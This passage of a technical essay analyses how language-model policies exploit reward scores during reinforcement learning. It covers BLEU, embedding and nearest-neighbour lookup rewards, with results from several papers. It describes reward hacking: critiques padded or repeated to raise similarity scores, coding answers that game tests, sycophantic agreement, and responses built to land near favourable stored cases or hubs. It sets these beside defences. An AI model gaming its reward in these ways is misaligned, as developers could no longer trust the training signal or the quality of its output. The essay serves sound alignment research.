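BLEU came close to the reward model on the first two models and slightly beat it on the third. Two of the paper's authors also found the results similar when they compared 120 pairs of responses from the 7B models without knowing which was which. They judged the BLEU-trained model better or tied in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

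The improvement seems to have come mostly from the references. Ordinary supervised training on them, shown in the last column of the table, did about as well as reinforcement learning with BLEU, or better, in the same number of steps. A lookup score built from one rater's choices has no reference answers to draw on, so it can't be expected to produce gains of this size.

One pass through 5,000 prompts is moderate optimization pressure, and no model in the table collapsed. The same paper also reports smaller runs on the 1,000 hardest prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's average went from 45.3 in the smaller run to 44.6 in the larger one with BLEU, and from 44.1 to 45.9 with the reward model. BLEU may level off sooner, but this is weak evidence because the differences are small and the larger run also used easier prompts.

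Poor references hurt training more than exploitation of the score did. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references for the smaller run, the average was 34.6, barely above the 34.3 before training. Gemini's answers were about 4.5 times as long as the responses in the Chatbot Arena comparisons, and BLEU distinguishes poorly between two responses when the reference is much longer than either.

It can be hard to tell whether a policy is exploiting a score. After training with BLEU, 27% of the 7B model's answers and 52% of the 3B model's began with "Certainly!". The word appeared in fewer than 1% of the references, so it could hardly have raised the score, although it looks like a trick for doing so. Chang and colleagues think that reinforcement learning amplified a habit the model already had. Training with the reward model produced a similar habit of opening with "Sure!".

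GRPO would also treat a lookup score differently from a KL-penalized method, because it usually divides the difference between each response's score and the group average by the group's standard deviation. Only relative differences then matter. If a group contained only the two mortgage answers from the earlier example, with lookup scores of 0.61 and 0.59, GRPO would reinforce the first as strongly as if the scores had been 1 and 0. If all the responses tie, as they can with a coarse lookup score, the prompt has no effect on the policy apart from any KL penalty.

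### Rewards based on embeddings

BERTScore compares embeddings, as lookup does, whereas BLEU compares words. Chang and colleagues also tried BERTScore as the reward in their smaller runs, with five references per prompt. The model trained with it reached 44.2, about the same as the 44.1 reached with the reward model.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared BERTScore with learned scores on long answers, such as explanations and essays. Their learned reward model had 3 billion parameters and came from about 80,000 comparisons, with a loss like Bradley-Terry's. They also built PrefBERT, a much smaller network trained on human ratings, which reads the reference along with the response. All the policies used GRPO, and the ratings run from 1 to 5:

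| Reward | 3B policy, rated by people | 3B policy, rated by GPT-4 | 1.5B policy, rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| BERTScore | 3.23 | 3.49 | 2.47 |
| Learned reward model | 2.55 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| PrefBERT | 3.36 | 3.98 | 3.74 |

The human ratings fit the hypothesis well. The learned reward model scored longer answers higher, and within 60 steps the policy trained on it was filling the maximum length of 1,024 tokens. Its answers averaged 710 words, compared with 194 for the starting model, and people disliked them. GPT-4 gave them the highest rating of any 3B policy, probably because language-model judges also tend to favour long answers. Under BERTScore, answers stayed at about 180 words, and people rated them almost the same as before training.

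PrefBERT is a learned score, yet people preferred its policy to the others. (Its reported overall rating of 3.36 may be too low, since its reported rating on each of the three datasets is at least 3.5.) This may be because PrefBERT compares the response with a reference, while the ordinary reward model uses only the prompt and the response. But BLEURT also uses a reference, and it gave the hotel review a high score whatever the reference was, so a reference helps only if the score depends on it.

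The 1.5B results are evidence against matching scores. Training on BERTScore reduced the share of answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or higher from 39% to 6.5%. Li and colleagues collected human ratings only for larger models, so GPT-4's bias toward longer answers may exaggerate the fall, but the fall is too large to dismiss.

Poor references may partly explain these results. Many came from a Reddit forum, where the answers are casual and sometimes wrong. Training the 1.5B model to imitate the same references directly gave it a rating of 2.57, almost as low as the 2.47 it got from training against BERTScore. If the references are worse than what the model already writes, training against even a perfect matching score will make the model worse, without it exploiting any flaw in the score. Lookup can avoid this particular problem because mediocre stored cases can be given low labels.

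Better references seem to produce better results. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain answers to questions from the Italian medical-school entrance exam, using references written by tutors. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, language-model judges gave the policy trained on embedding similarity an Elo rating of 1,554, compared with 1,507 for one trained on word overlap and 1,467 for the starting model. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses, and the lead over word overlap corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. The researchers report no exploitation but warn that a policy could still find a way to exploit the score. They also rewarded correct final answers separately, which would have limited how far an explanation could drift.

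Their reward deals with a problem that lookup has as well. Embeddings of explanations are all fairly similar, so a bland explanation gets a high cosine with any reference. To correct for this, Pappone and colleagues subtract the response's similarity to the average explanation and multiply the result by 4:

$$R=4\,\big[\cos(v,g)-\cos(v,m)\big]$$

Here $v$, $g$ and $m$ are the embeddings of the response, the reference and the average explanation. A response that is as close to the average explanation as to its reference gets zero reward. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a similar adjusted reward to train a model that summarizes group opinions, with the average of 3,000 statements as the baseline.

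With the correction, the reference no longer has the highest possible score, so matching loses the guarantee that made it safer than lookup. Suppose the cosine between the reference and the average is 0.75. An exact copy of the reference then scores $4\times(1-0.75)=1$. The best direction for $v$ is $g-m$ (with both scaled to length 1), which scores $4\sqrt{2-2\times0.75}\approx 2.8$, although its cosine with the reference is only 0.35. There may be no text with that embedding, and Pappone and colleagues observed rewards spread between 0 and 1, so their policy apparently didn't produce one.

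An embedding can also leave out something that matters to the reader. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. Their encoder places sentences with the same meaning close together in either language, so mixing the languages barely lowers the reward. They therefore added a rule that checks which script the output uses. Without it, the model often mixed the two languages.

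They describe the mixing as reward hacking, but their numbers don't quite fit that description. In runs that combined BLEU with embedding similarity, the model's similarity to the reference started at 0.56 and ended at 0.62 with the rule and 0.23 without it. A policy exploiting the embedding would have raised the similarity, so the run without the rule looks more like training that went wrong.

With the rule in place and no BLEU, similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.72 on translation and from 0.58 to 0.64 on headlines. Small differences in similarity seem to be a poor guide to quality, even when the reference answers the same prompt. On headlines, a model that imitated the references directly had a slightly higher similarity of 0.65, but GPT-5.2 preferred the reinforcement-learning model in 51% of comparisons and the imitating model in 35%. On translation, the imitating model had a larger lead,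 0.83 to 0.72, and GPT-5.2 preferred it.

### Padding and repetition

The clearest recent example of a model exploiting a matching score involves a score that compares lists of points instead of embeddings. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models that write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. Part of the reward was the similarity between the model's critique and a human one. A separate language model extracted the points from each critique and matched them.

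The reward first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The policy learned to write far too many criticisms. Suppose the human made four points. A critique with 20 points that includes all four has a recall of 100%, while a focused critique with three of the four and one other point has a recall of 75%. The training reward rose while benchmark performance fell, which is the pattern of overoptimization.

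Wang and colleagues then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. F1 penalizes padding. The 20-point critique's precision of 20% lowers its F1 to 33%, while the focused critique has an F1 of 75%.

This held up for a while, but in long training runs the policy began to repeat identical criticisms. Its answers became very long and the similarity reward kept rising, while it got worse at choosing the better response. Repetition can raise F1 if the matching model counts every copy. Suppose the human made two points, and the policy makes one of them and adds three irrelevant ones. Precision is 25%, recall is 50%, and F1 is 33%. If the policy writes the correct point ten times, precision rises to 10 out of 13 and F1 to 61%, above the 50% a critique needed to earn the reward. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the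 matching model to check for repeated arguments first.

Lookup doesn't count points, so padding wouldn't automatically raise a response's score. But it has no penalty for padding either, so a response can become more tedious with no change in score if the extra text leaves the nearest stored cases and their weights unchanged.

In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to do the matching. Recall over all the points correctly classified 94% of the critiques as good or bad, compared with 86% for F1. Both scored 92% when only the main points counted. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have selected the all-points version of recall, which the policy learned to exploit first.

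## How can a policy exploit the embedding space?

A lookup score depends only on a response's embedding and the labels of the nearest stored cases. This gives a policy several ways to raise its score without writing better responses. There are no direct experiments on lookup scores, so the evidence comes from theory, measurements of encoders, and attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers and learned reward models.

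### What the encoder leaves out

Let $e(x,y)$ be the embedding of a response together with its prompt. The true reward splits into two parts:

$$R(x,y)=g\big(e(x,y)\big)+\delta(x,y)$$

Here $g(e)$ is the average true reward of the starting policy's responses with embedding $e$, and $\delta$ is a particular response's true reward minus that average, so $\delta$ averages zero at every embedding.

At best, more stored cases bring the lookup score closer to $g$. Suppose two answers about a medicine share an embedding. One gives the correct dose and is worth 0.9, while the other gives a wrong dose and is worth 0.1. If the starting policy writes the correct answer 90% of the time, $g$ is 0.82, and $\delta$ is 0.08 for the correct answer and −0.72 for the wrong one. A million stored cases at that embedding would give a very precise estimate of the 0.82 average, but both answers would still get the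 same lookup score.

Selecting for high scores doesn't help either. Among responses with the same embedding, best-of-n chooses at random, so it gives the wrong dose 10% of the time whatever $n$ is. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same effect, because it multiplies the probabilities of both answers by the same factor. In both cases $\delta$ still averages zero, so optimization neither favours its bad values nor selects against them.

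Reinforcement learning only approximates that formula. An update that makes answers shorter, for example, could also make wrong doses more common. If their share rose from 10% to 50%, the true reward would fall from 0.82 to 0.5 while the lookup score stayed the same. Only the KL penalty would counteract the change, and its effect would be rather weak. The shift adds about 0.5 nats of KL divergence, which is equivalent to losing 0.05 points of score at $\beta=0.1$.

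The problem is worse if the stored cases come from a more careful writer than the policy. If 98% of the stored answers at this embedding gave the correct dose, the lookup score would approach 0.88, even for a policy that gets half its doses wrong.

Real encoders rarely give two different texts exactly the same vector, and when the vectors differ, $\delta$ is strictly zero and lookup could learn everything from enough data. But to distinguish two answers with very similar embeddings, lookup would need stored cases spaced more closely than those two embeddings. With any realistic record, it finds the same neighbours for both answers and gives them nearly the same weights, so in practice the difference between the answers belongs in $\delta$.

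### How close are opposite meanings?

Changing one word or number can reverse the value of a response and barely move its embedding. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check from a working system that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning, all of which had cosines of at least 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in an instruction about patients with chest tightness gave a cosine of 0.96. Harmless rewordings had cosines between 0.87 and 0.99, so a stricter threshold would not have worked much better.

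On the separately written part of the test, changed quantities and weakened requirements were harder to detect by embedding distance than negation. Changing a quantity moved the text further from the original than a harmless rewording did only about 7% of the time. The figure was about 13% for weakening "must" to "should" and 44% for negation, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tests like this understate how sensitive encoders are to meaning. A reversal usually changes one word and a rewording changes many, so the cosine partly measures how much of the wording changed. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equal amounts of wording with the original, the two best encoders ranked them correctly 79% to 90% of the time, though the tests had only ten pairs per condition. For lookup, the comparison without matched wording may still be the relevant one, because an answer that copies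 a winning case but gets one number wrong can easily be closer to that case than a correct answer in different words.

The same thing happens with long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example about research grants, using the sentence encoder SONAR. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that only some encoders can separate negation from harmless changes.

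Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how well embeddings distinguish numbers, in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. Averaged over 13 encoders, the question's embedding was closer to the correct answer's embedding 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56% and older types 51%. Accuracy also depended on the number's format. One encoder reached 74% on decimals such as 0.8, but overall accuracy on four-digit whole numbers was at chance.

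This test requires the encoder to represent that 20 is more than 15, so a poor result doesn't prove that the number is missing from the embedding. But nearest-neighbour lookup uses only distances, so it wouldn't benefit from information they don't reflect.

### Empty regions and borders between cases

Lookup scores stay flat far from the data, so a worthless response in an empty region of the embedding space can get a high score from its neighbours' labels. Suppose half of the stored cases won, and the five nearest neighbours of a garbled response are effectively random. The response then has a one in 32 chance of a perfect score. If 1% of the starting policy's responses are garbled and a quarter of the others have perfect scores, only about one in 800 of the top-scoring responses is garbled, so best-of-n would rarely return one.

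Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable because there are many kinds of garbled text, and the policy only needs to find one whose nearest neighbours all won their comparisons. That text would score 1, which gives it no advantage on prompts where ordinary responses also score 1, but it would earn a higher reward on prompts where they score lower.

Closer to the data, the score can jump at the border between two cells. With $k=1$, a response at a distance of 0.30 from a losing case and 0.35 from a winning one scores 0. If the two cases are 0.5 apart, the distance to the border is

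$$\frac{0.35^2-0.30^2}{2\times 0.5}\approx 0.03.$$

For embeddings of length 1, a cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of 0.28, so a rewording with that cosine moves the response almost nine times the distance to the border, though mostly in other directions. If the movement is spread evenly over 50 directions, about one rewording in five crosses the border and raises the score from 0 to 1. With 1,000 directions, about one in 8,000 does, which is rare, but best-of-n can still find one.

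Crossing a border like this does little direct harm, since a reworded answer is usually about as good as the original. It does harm indirectly, because optimization then favours wordings that happen to score well, and these tie with responses that are actually better. Using five neighbours with equal weights limits each jump in score to 0.2, because only one label changes at a time.

### Why a small $k$ can be fragile

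In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) worked out how easily small changes to an input can fool a classifier in which the $k$ nearest cases vote on a label of 0 or 1. They defined the *robustness radius* of an input as the distance to the closest point that gets a different label.

Their first result is that if $k$ stays fixed while the number of stored cases grows, the robustness radius shrinks to zero wherever the label is uncertain. The theorem requires $\eta$, the probability that a response at a given point wins its comparison, to be continuous and strictly between 0 and 1. It also requires the data to be spread smoothly around the point rather than concentrated at isolated values.

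The proof uses the fact that, as the record grows, even a tiny ball around the input contains many separate groups of $k$ neighbouring cases. Each group has a chance of about $\eta^k$ of containing only wins and about $(1-\eta)^k$ of containing only losses. Both chances are above zero, so with enough groups the ball will contain both kinds, and a small move from one to the other changes the label.

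More data can make the problem of lucky neighbours worse. In a poor region where responses win only 20% of the time, about one in 3,100 groups of five neighbours has five wins. A rater with 1,000 cases there has 200 groups, probably none with five wins, whereas a rater with 100,000 cases has 20,000 groups and would have about six with five wins.

A classifier can be accurate and still have this weakness. When the best possible classifier is 90% accurate, the accuracy of a classifier with $k=1$ approaches 82%, by a classic formula that Wang and colleagues cite. But that classifier's robustness radius goes to zero throughout the uncertain region.

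The weakness goes away if $k$ grows fast enough with the number of stored cases. Wang and colleagues prove that for $N$ cases in $D$ dimensions, $k$ of the order of $\sqrt{DN\log N}$ is sufficient. Every ball with that many cases then has an average label close to its expected value, which leaves no chance deviations to exploit. In the limit of large $N$, the classifier is robust wherever the best possible classifier is. It is not known whether $k$ has to grow this fast.

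For one rater, this $k$ is far too large. Ignoring constants, a record of 1,000 cases in ten dimensions requires about 260 neighbours, more than a quarter of the record. In 1,000 dimensions it requires about 2,600, which is more cases than the record contains. With that many dimensions, the required $k$ exceeds the number of cases until the record reaches about 9,100.

### Deleting unreliable cases

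Wang and colleagues therefore propose a modified rule that still uses $k=1$ but first removes unreliable cases. The algorithm keeps a stored case if a clear majority of the surrounding cases shares its label and every case within a distance $r$ has a clear majority for the same label. It then keeps as many of the other cases as it can, provided that any two remaining cases with opposite labels are more than $r$ apart. A new input gets the label of the nearest remaining case.

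With high probability, this rule has a robustness radius of at least $r-2\tau$, where $\tau$ is a margin that can be small with plenty of data. The guarantee covers inputs in dense regions where the expected label is clearly above or below one half, at the input and for some distance around it. It holds with some label noise and, unlike the theorem for large $k$, does not require averaging over hundreds of neighbours for each new input.

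Each check still needs many neighbours. It takes $3\log(2N/\alpha)/\Delta^2$ of them, where $\alpha$ is the allowed probability of error and $\Delta$ is how far the neighbours' average label must be from one half. If a rater's choices give 1,000 stored cases ($N=1{,}000$) and good responses win 70% of the time, $\Delta$ can be at most 0.2, and with $\alpha=0.1$ each check needs about 740 neighbours. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 0.45, which requires more than 95% of the neighbours to agree, and one rater's win-or-lose labels would rarely be that consistent.

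The modified rule resisted attacks better than ordinary nearest neighbours when the data were dense, on datasets with two and seven dimensions. On images of handwritten digits, with 784 dimensions and 2,000 training examples, it did slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones. Text embeddings of one rater's record are more like the digits, with many dimensions and few cases.

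Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, prove that the unmodified nearest-neighbour rule with $k=1$ becomes robust, given enough data, if inputs with opposite labels are always more than $2r$ apart. Preference data don't satisfy this condition, because a mediocre response can win or lose depending on its opponent. For such data they prove a similar guarantee for nearest neighbours after pruning, but only of the best achievable robustness, not perfect robustness.

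### Where the theory stops applying to text

These theorems concern an attacker who starts from a genuine input and can move it only a short distance. A policy can instead write a completely different response, and optimization pressure tends to move its responses away from the dense regions that the guarantees cover.

In another respect, the theory makes the attacker too strong. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) describes a search that provably finds the smallest change that fools a nearest-neighbour classifier. Applied to lookup, the search would return a vector, but a policy can only reach embeddings of texts it can write, and there may be no readable text with that embedding.

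The theory's most serious problem is its assumption that nearby inputs deserve the same label. The instructions to withhold and to administer the drug had a cosine similarity of 0.96, so their embeddings were about 0.28 apart. A classifier with a robustness radius of 0.3 at either one must give both the same label. Making lookup more robust to small movements protects against responses that score well because they happen to land near a favourable example, but it also stops lookup from distinguishing inputs that the encoder wrongly places close together.

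### Stored cases that are near everything

A few stored cases can influence far more scores than the rest. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point in a dataset was among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other points. The counts are fairly even in low dimensions, but in high dimensions some points become *hubs*, which are neighbours of very many others, while many points are neighbours of almost none.

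The researchers measured this by the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. With 10,000 uniformly distributed random points and $k=5$, the skewness rose from 0.1 in 3 dimensions to 5.4 in 100. For normally distributed points, it rose from 0.1 to 19.2. Hubs arise because points near the centre of the data are slightly closer to everything else, and this advantage grows with the number of dimensions. When the data form clusters, the hubs tend to be near the cluster centres.

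The strength of hubs depends more on the data's intrinsic dimension than on the length of the vectors, so long vectors don't always produce strong hubs. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of coordinates needed to preserve the distances between points. Across 50 real datasets, its rank correlation with skewness was 0.80, compared with 0.62 for vector length.

Modern text encoders can produce hubs too. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test that searched 100,000 passages and recorded the ten nearest to each of 6,980 queries. With a conventional encoder, the skewness was 71.3, and 74% of the passages never appeared. About half would have been missing even if passages had filled the 69,800 places on the lists at random. An encoder that places texts in a curved space reduced the skewness to 17.0, so the severity depends a lot on the encoder.

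In a record of 1,000 cases with $k=5$, the average case is retrieved in 0.5% of lookups. Suppose a hub is retrieved in 20% of them, and it won its only comparison because its opponent was terrible. With equal weights, that label adds 0.2 to a fifth of all scores. A policy could gain the extra 0.2 by writing responses near the centre of a cluster, which would probably be bland and typical of their topic.

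Radovanović and colleagues call a hub "bad" if its label often disagrees with those of the points around it. Giving such hubs less weight made nearest-neighbour classification more accurate on a selection of high-dimensional datasets. Hubs don't occur when a lookup uses every case within a fixed distance instead of a fixed number of the nearest cases.

One rater's small record may make hubs a bigger problem. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) shows theoretically that central hubs persist under cosine distance, but that it becomes harder for a single point to remain the nearest neighbour of all the others as the number of stored points grows. It also notes that text embeddings cluster by topic, so a hub is more likely to dominate one topic than the whole record.

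A policy might also create hubs if the rater keeps judging its responses and the developer adds them to the record. If the record is fixed, the policy can only exploit existing hubs. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) shows how effective deliberate hubs can be in image and audio searches. One was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 queries, whereas the most common natural hub was the top result for 102. Defences against natural hubs failed when the attacker targeted only queries about a chosen concept.

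### Praise carried over from another prompt

A rater labels a response to one prompt, but nearest-neighbour lookup can apply that label to the same response under a different prompt. Developers encode the prompt along with the response to prevent this. However, some encoders average the vectors of all the tokens, and responses are often much longer than prompts, so the prompt may have little effect on the embedding.

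Suppose a 300-token response follows a 20-token prompt. If the token vectors within each part are identical, and those of the two prompts and the response are at right angles to one another, the response under either prompt has almost the same embedding:

$$\cos=\frac{300^2}{300^2+20^2}\approx 0.996$$

In a real encoder, each token's vector depends on the surrounding text, so this is only a rough guide. But if it is approximately right, a policy that copies a long winning response word for word will score close to 1 on almost any short prompt. The hotel review that BLEURT rated highly as a translation of anything is an extreme example of the same kind of failure.

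Some exploits would be harder to notice. A rater might reward an answer about chest pain for recommending a doctor. A policy could then score well by giving the same advice, in much the same words, to someone with a paper cut. The topics are close enough for the chest pain answer to be among the nearest neighbours, and the encoder may put little weight on the difference in urgency.

### Which weaknesses would optimization find?

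Attacks on neural networks usually use the gradient of the output to find the small change to the input that raises it fastest. With $k=1$, a lookup score is constant within each cell, so these attacks have no gradient to follow there.

The lack of a useful slope in a nearest-neighbour score gives little protection. Wang and colleagues fitted a smooth kernel score to a nearest-neighbour classifier's stored cases and followed the slope of that score. The resulting attacks also worked on the classifier itself, although less well than attacks that moved directly towards a case with the opposite label. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning don't need a slope, since they only compare the scores of complete responses.

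Best-of-n can only exploit weaknesses that appear in the starting policy's samples. If the starting policy produces an exploit once in a million responses, best-of-1,000 has a 0.1% chance of drawing it. Best-of-n would therefore mostly select responses whose neighbours happen to have high scores, wordings just across a border, and bland responses near hubs, because these occur among ordinary responses. Errors that the encoder doesn't capture would remain about as common as they were among the starting policy's responses with similar embeddings.

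Reinforcement learning can reach much rarer exploits if it finds them in steps. Suppose an exploit combines three independent habits, each of which appears in 1% of responses. The complete exploit then appears in one response in a million. At that starting rate, a training run with 40,000 responses, such as 5,000 prompts with eight responses each, has only a 4% chance of producing it at least once. But each habit appears about 400 times, so the policy can learn all three separately if each one raises the score on its own.

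Whether it gets that chance depends on $k$. With $k=1$, the first two habits may leave the response in the same cell, so the score doesn't change. With $k=5$, each habit can replace one losing neighbour with a winning one and raise the score by 0.2. A larger $k$ therefore reduces the effect of lucky labels, but it can also give reinforcement learning a series of small score increases that lead to exploits best-of-n would never find, such as copying praised responses across prompts or moving into distant empty regions.

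### Searching for false high scores in learned reward models

Researchers have trained policies to find responses that learned reward models score too highly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave a policy a high reward for responses that a target reward model scored above the starting policy's average and a second reward model scored very low. The reward was $R_1-\lambda R_2$, where $R_1$ is the target model's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score, and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1.

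In a simulated test, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences, and the target had 8 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the policy's response to another response that the gold model rated higher. A stricter criterion required the response to score above average on the target while its gold score was among the very lowest for the starting policy's responses.

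| Source of the responses | Success on test prompts | Success by the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to find false high scores | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary policy, trained three times too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Baseline based on responses from other prompts | 0% | 0% |

The trained attacks also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Some of the responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

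The gap between 100% and 7.6% shows how many weaknesses ordinary optimization can miss. The attacking policy did have two advantages, since it could use a second reward model as a guide and the researchers kept the most promising of four attempts for each prompt. But because ordinary optimization can miss weaknesses, a few successful training runs against a lookup score wouldn't show that the score was hard to exploit. A fair comparison would run the same targeted search against both the lookup score and the learned reward model.

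The bottom row of the table is encouraging for learned reward models because responses from other prompts apparently never fooled the target, although nobody had searched for especially transferable ones. If the averaging example is roughly right, a simple lookup score would do badly on this test, since a borrowed response that was a winning case would score close to 1.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also trained a policy to exploit a fixed reward model. At the same time, they trained an "auditor", a small network that takes the reward model's internal representation of a response and estimates whether the response is an exploit. They then used the auditor during ordinary training to reduce the rewards for suspected exploits.

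In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning without the auditor raised the share of coding answers that gamed the tests from 3.8% to 56.9%. With the auditor, the share was 18.4%. The share of answers that gave in to a user's mistaken disagreement rose from 34.1% to 67.6% without the auditor and to 36.4% with it.

The auditor could do this only because the representation contained signs of the exploits that the reward model's final score did not reflect. Nearest-neighbour lookup in the same space might also distinguish exploits from genuinely good responses, if the two lie far apart. But the auditor learned from many examples of exploits, which one rater's record would probably not contain, and Beigi and colleagues did not test whether distance alone would separate the two.

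### Is the encoder a weakness of both scores?

Two scores that share a frozen encoder lose the same information, but much of what nearest-neighbour lookup misses is still in the embedding. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied text encoders from systems that match captions to images. Adding "not" to a concept changed its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95 between the original and negated embeddings. The changes for different concepts pointed in fairly similar directions (average cosine 0.62).

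A learned reward model can give that direction a large weight. If the weight is 3, a movement of 0.31 along it changes a linear score by 0.93. With nearest-neighbour lookup, the same movement may leave the five nearest neighbours unchanged and barely change the score.

Detecting a negation isn't enough to judge whether it is correct. Whether "this drug is safe" is better than "this drug is not safe" depends on the drug, so a fixed weight on negation would raise or lower the scores of true and false statements alike. A large language model retrained as a reward model can draw on what it has learned about drugs, but a small network on top of a frozen encoder can use only the knowledge that the embedding retains. A few hundred choices from one rater are unlikely to supply the missing knowledge.

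A better encoder can also improve lookup. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) retrains encoders on sentences that differ in negation and hedging, and a developer could use the retrained encoders for either score. A developer could also use a trained reward model's internal representation for the lookup. Distances would then reflect more of what matters for preferences, but lookup would also miss the differences that the reward model misses.

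This also limits how useful it is to check one score against the other. Beigi and colleagues argue that comparing two reward models misses many exploits because both models learned the same biases from the same data. A lookup score and a reward model that share an encoder have a similar problem. A disagreement between them may reveal a lucky neighbour or a trend that the reward model has extended too far, but a wrong dose that leaves the embedding unchanged will change neither score.

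## Does refusing to score distant responses close the gaps?

Plain lookup can score a garbled response that is far from every stored example as high as a near copy of a winning answer. One fix is to trust a stored label less the farther it is from the response. No published experiment appears to have tested this on a lookup score built from one person's choices. Support for it comes from theory and from experiments with learned reward models and simulated robots.

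### Abstention and shrinkage

*Abstention* means returning no score, or a low default score, when the nearest stored case is farther away than some limit. In the earlier example with three stored cases on the detail scale, suppose the limit is 1 and the default is 0. Responses up to $z=3$ keep their lookup scores, and those beyond get 0. Responses between 1.5 and 3 now share the top score. If the policy starts evenly spread from 0 to 6, strong selection gives an average true reward of 0.68, compared with 0.26 under plain lookup. A limit of 0.5 raises the average to 0.73.

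With best-of-n, a developer can discard the candidates that have no score and return an ordinary response if none are left. Reinforcement learning usually needs a score for every response, so the developer has to choose a default. If the familiar answers to a hard question all score about 0.3, a default of 0.5, the average label, would reward the policy for writing something unfamiliar. The average label may be a fair estimate for an unfamiliar response from the starting policy, but an optimized policy's unfamiliar responses could be much worse, so a low default is safer.

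*Shrinkage* replaces the sharp limit with a gradual one. It uses the extra neighbour suggested earlier, with a small fixed weight $w_0$, but the label can be any default $\ell_0$ and not just the average:

$$s(z)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+w_0\,\ell_0}{\sum_i w_i+w_0}$$

The score approaches $\ell_0$ far from the data. With weights of $e^{-d^2}$, $w_0=0.1$ and $\ell_0=0$, the score on the detail scale is highest near $z=2.4$, where the true reward is 0.68. The peak is slightly past the best case, at $z=2$, because moving right reduces the influence of the worse case, at $z=1$, faster.

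*DeepAveragers* (2020) uses a similar idea for planning from a fixed record of experience. It builds on Gordon's averagers to compute rewards from the $k$ nearest recorded situations, and it penalizes moves that the record covers poorly.

### Subtracting uncertainty

A policy that maximizes estimated reward can pick a response whose estimate is unreliable. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives an example with two actions, in which the first has a very slightly higher estimate but far more uncertainty. The policy picks the first, although the second is the more reasonable choice.

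A *Gaussian process* provides both numbers. It treats the reward as an unknown function whose values are similar at nearby points, and it uses the data to compute a mean and a variance for every new point. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, fitted one directly to a person's comparisons, without giving each response a label first. They modelled the probability of preferring A to B as

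$$\Phi\left(\frac{R(A)-R(B)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets how inconsistent the person is. A robot showed people two attempts at a mini-golf shot and asked which they preferred. The team used the variance to choose informative questions, but a developer could also use it for caution. They assumed a small number of features to keep the computation manageable, and the golf shot needed only two, speed and angle. A text embedding has hundreds.

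How much uncertainty should a developer subtract? Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an answer by imagining an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of rewards with a worse one. The adversary pays $\beta$ for each nat of divergence from the original distribution. The worst case is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

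which equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ if the reward is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For simplicity, they use the same $\beta$ as in the KL penalty, so more optimization pressure brings a larger deduction.

Suppose a Gaussian process on the detail scale has a prior mean of 0.5, a prior standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of $e^{-d^2}$ between points a distance $d$ apart. At $z=6$, the data have almost no influence, so the predicted mean is about 0.5 and the variance about 0.09. With $\beta=0.1$, the score there is about $0.5-0.09/(2\times0.1)=0.05$. The score at $z=2$, the best stored case, is 0.8, so optimization stays there.

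The deduction at $z=6$ depends entirely on the prior standard deviation, which the developer chose. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the score would be 0.45. The formula can also deduct too much if the distribution isn't normal. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0. With $\beta=0.1$, the exact worst case is 0.16, while the variance formula gives about −0.09, lower than any of the ten scores.

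### A guaranteed minimum

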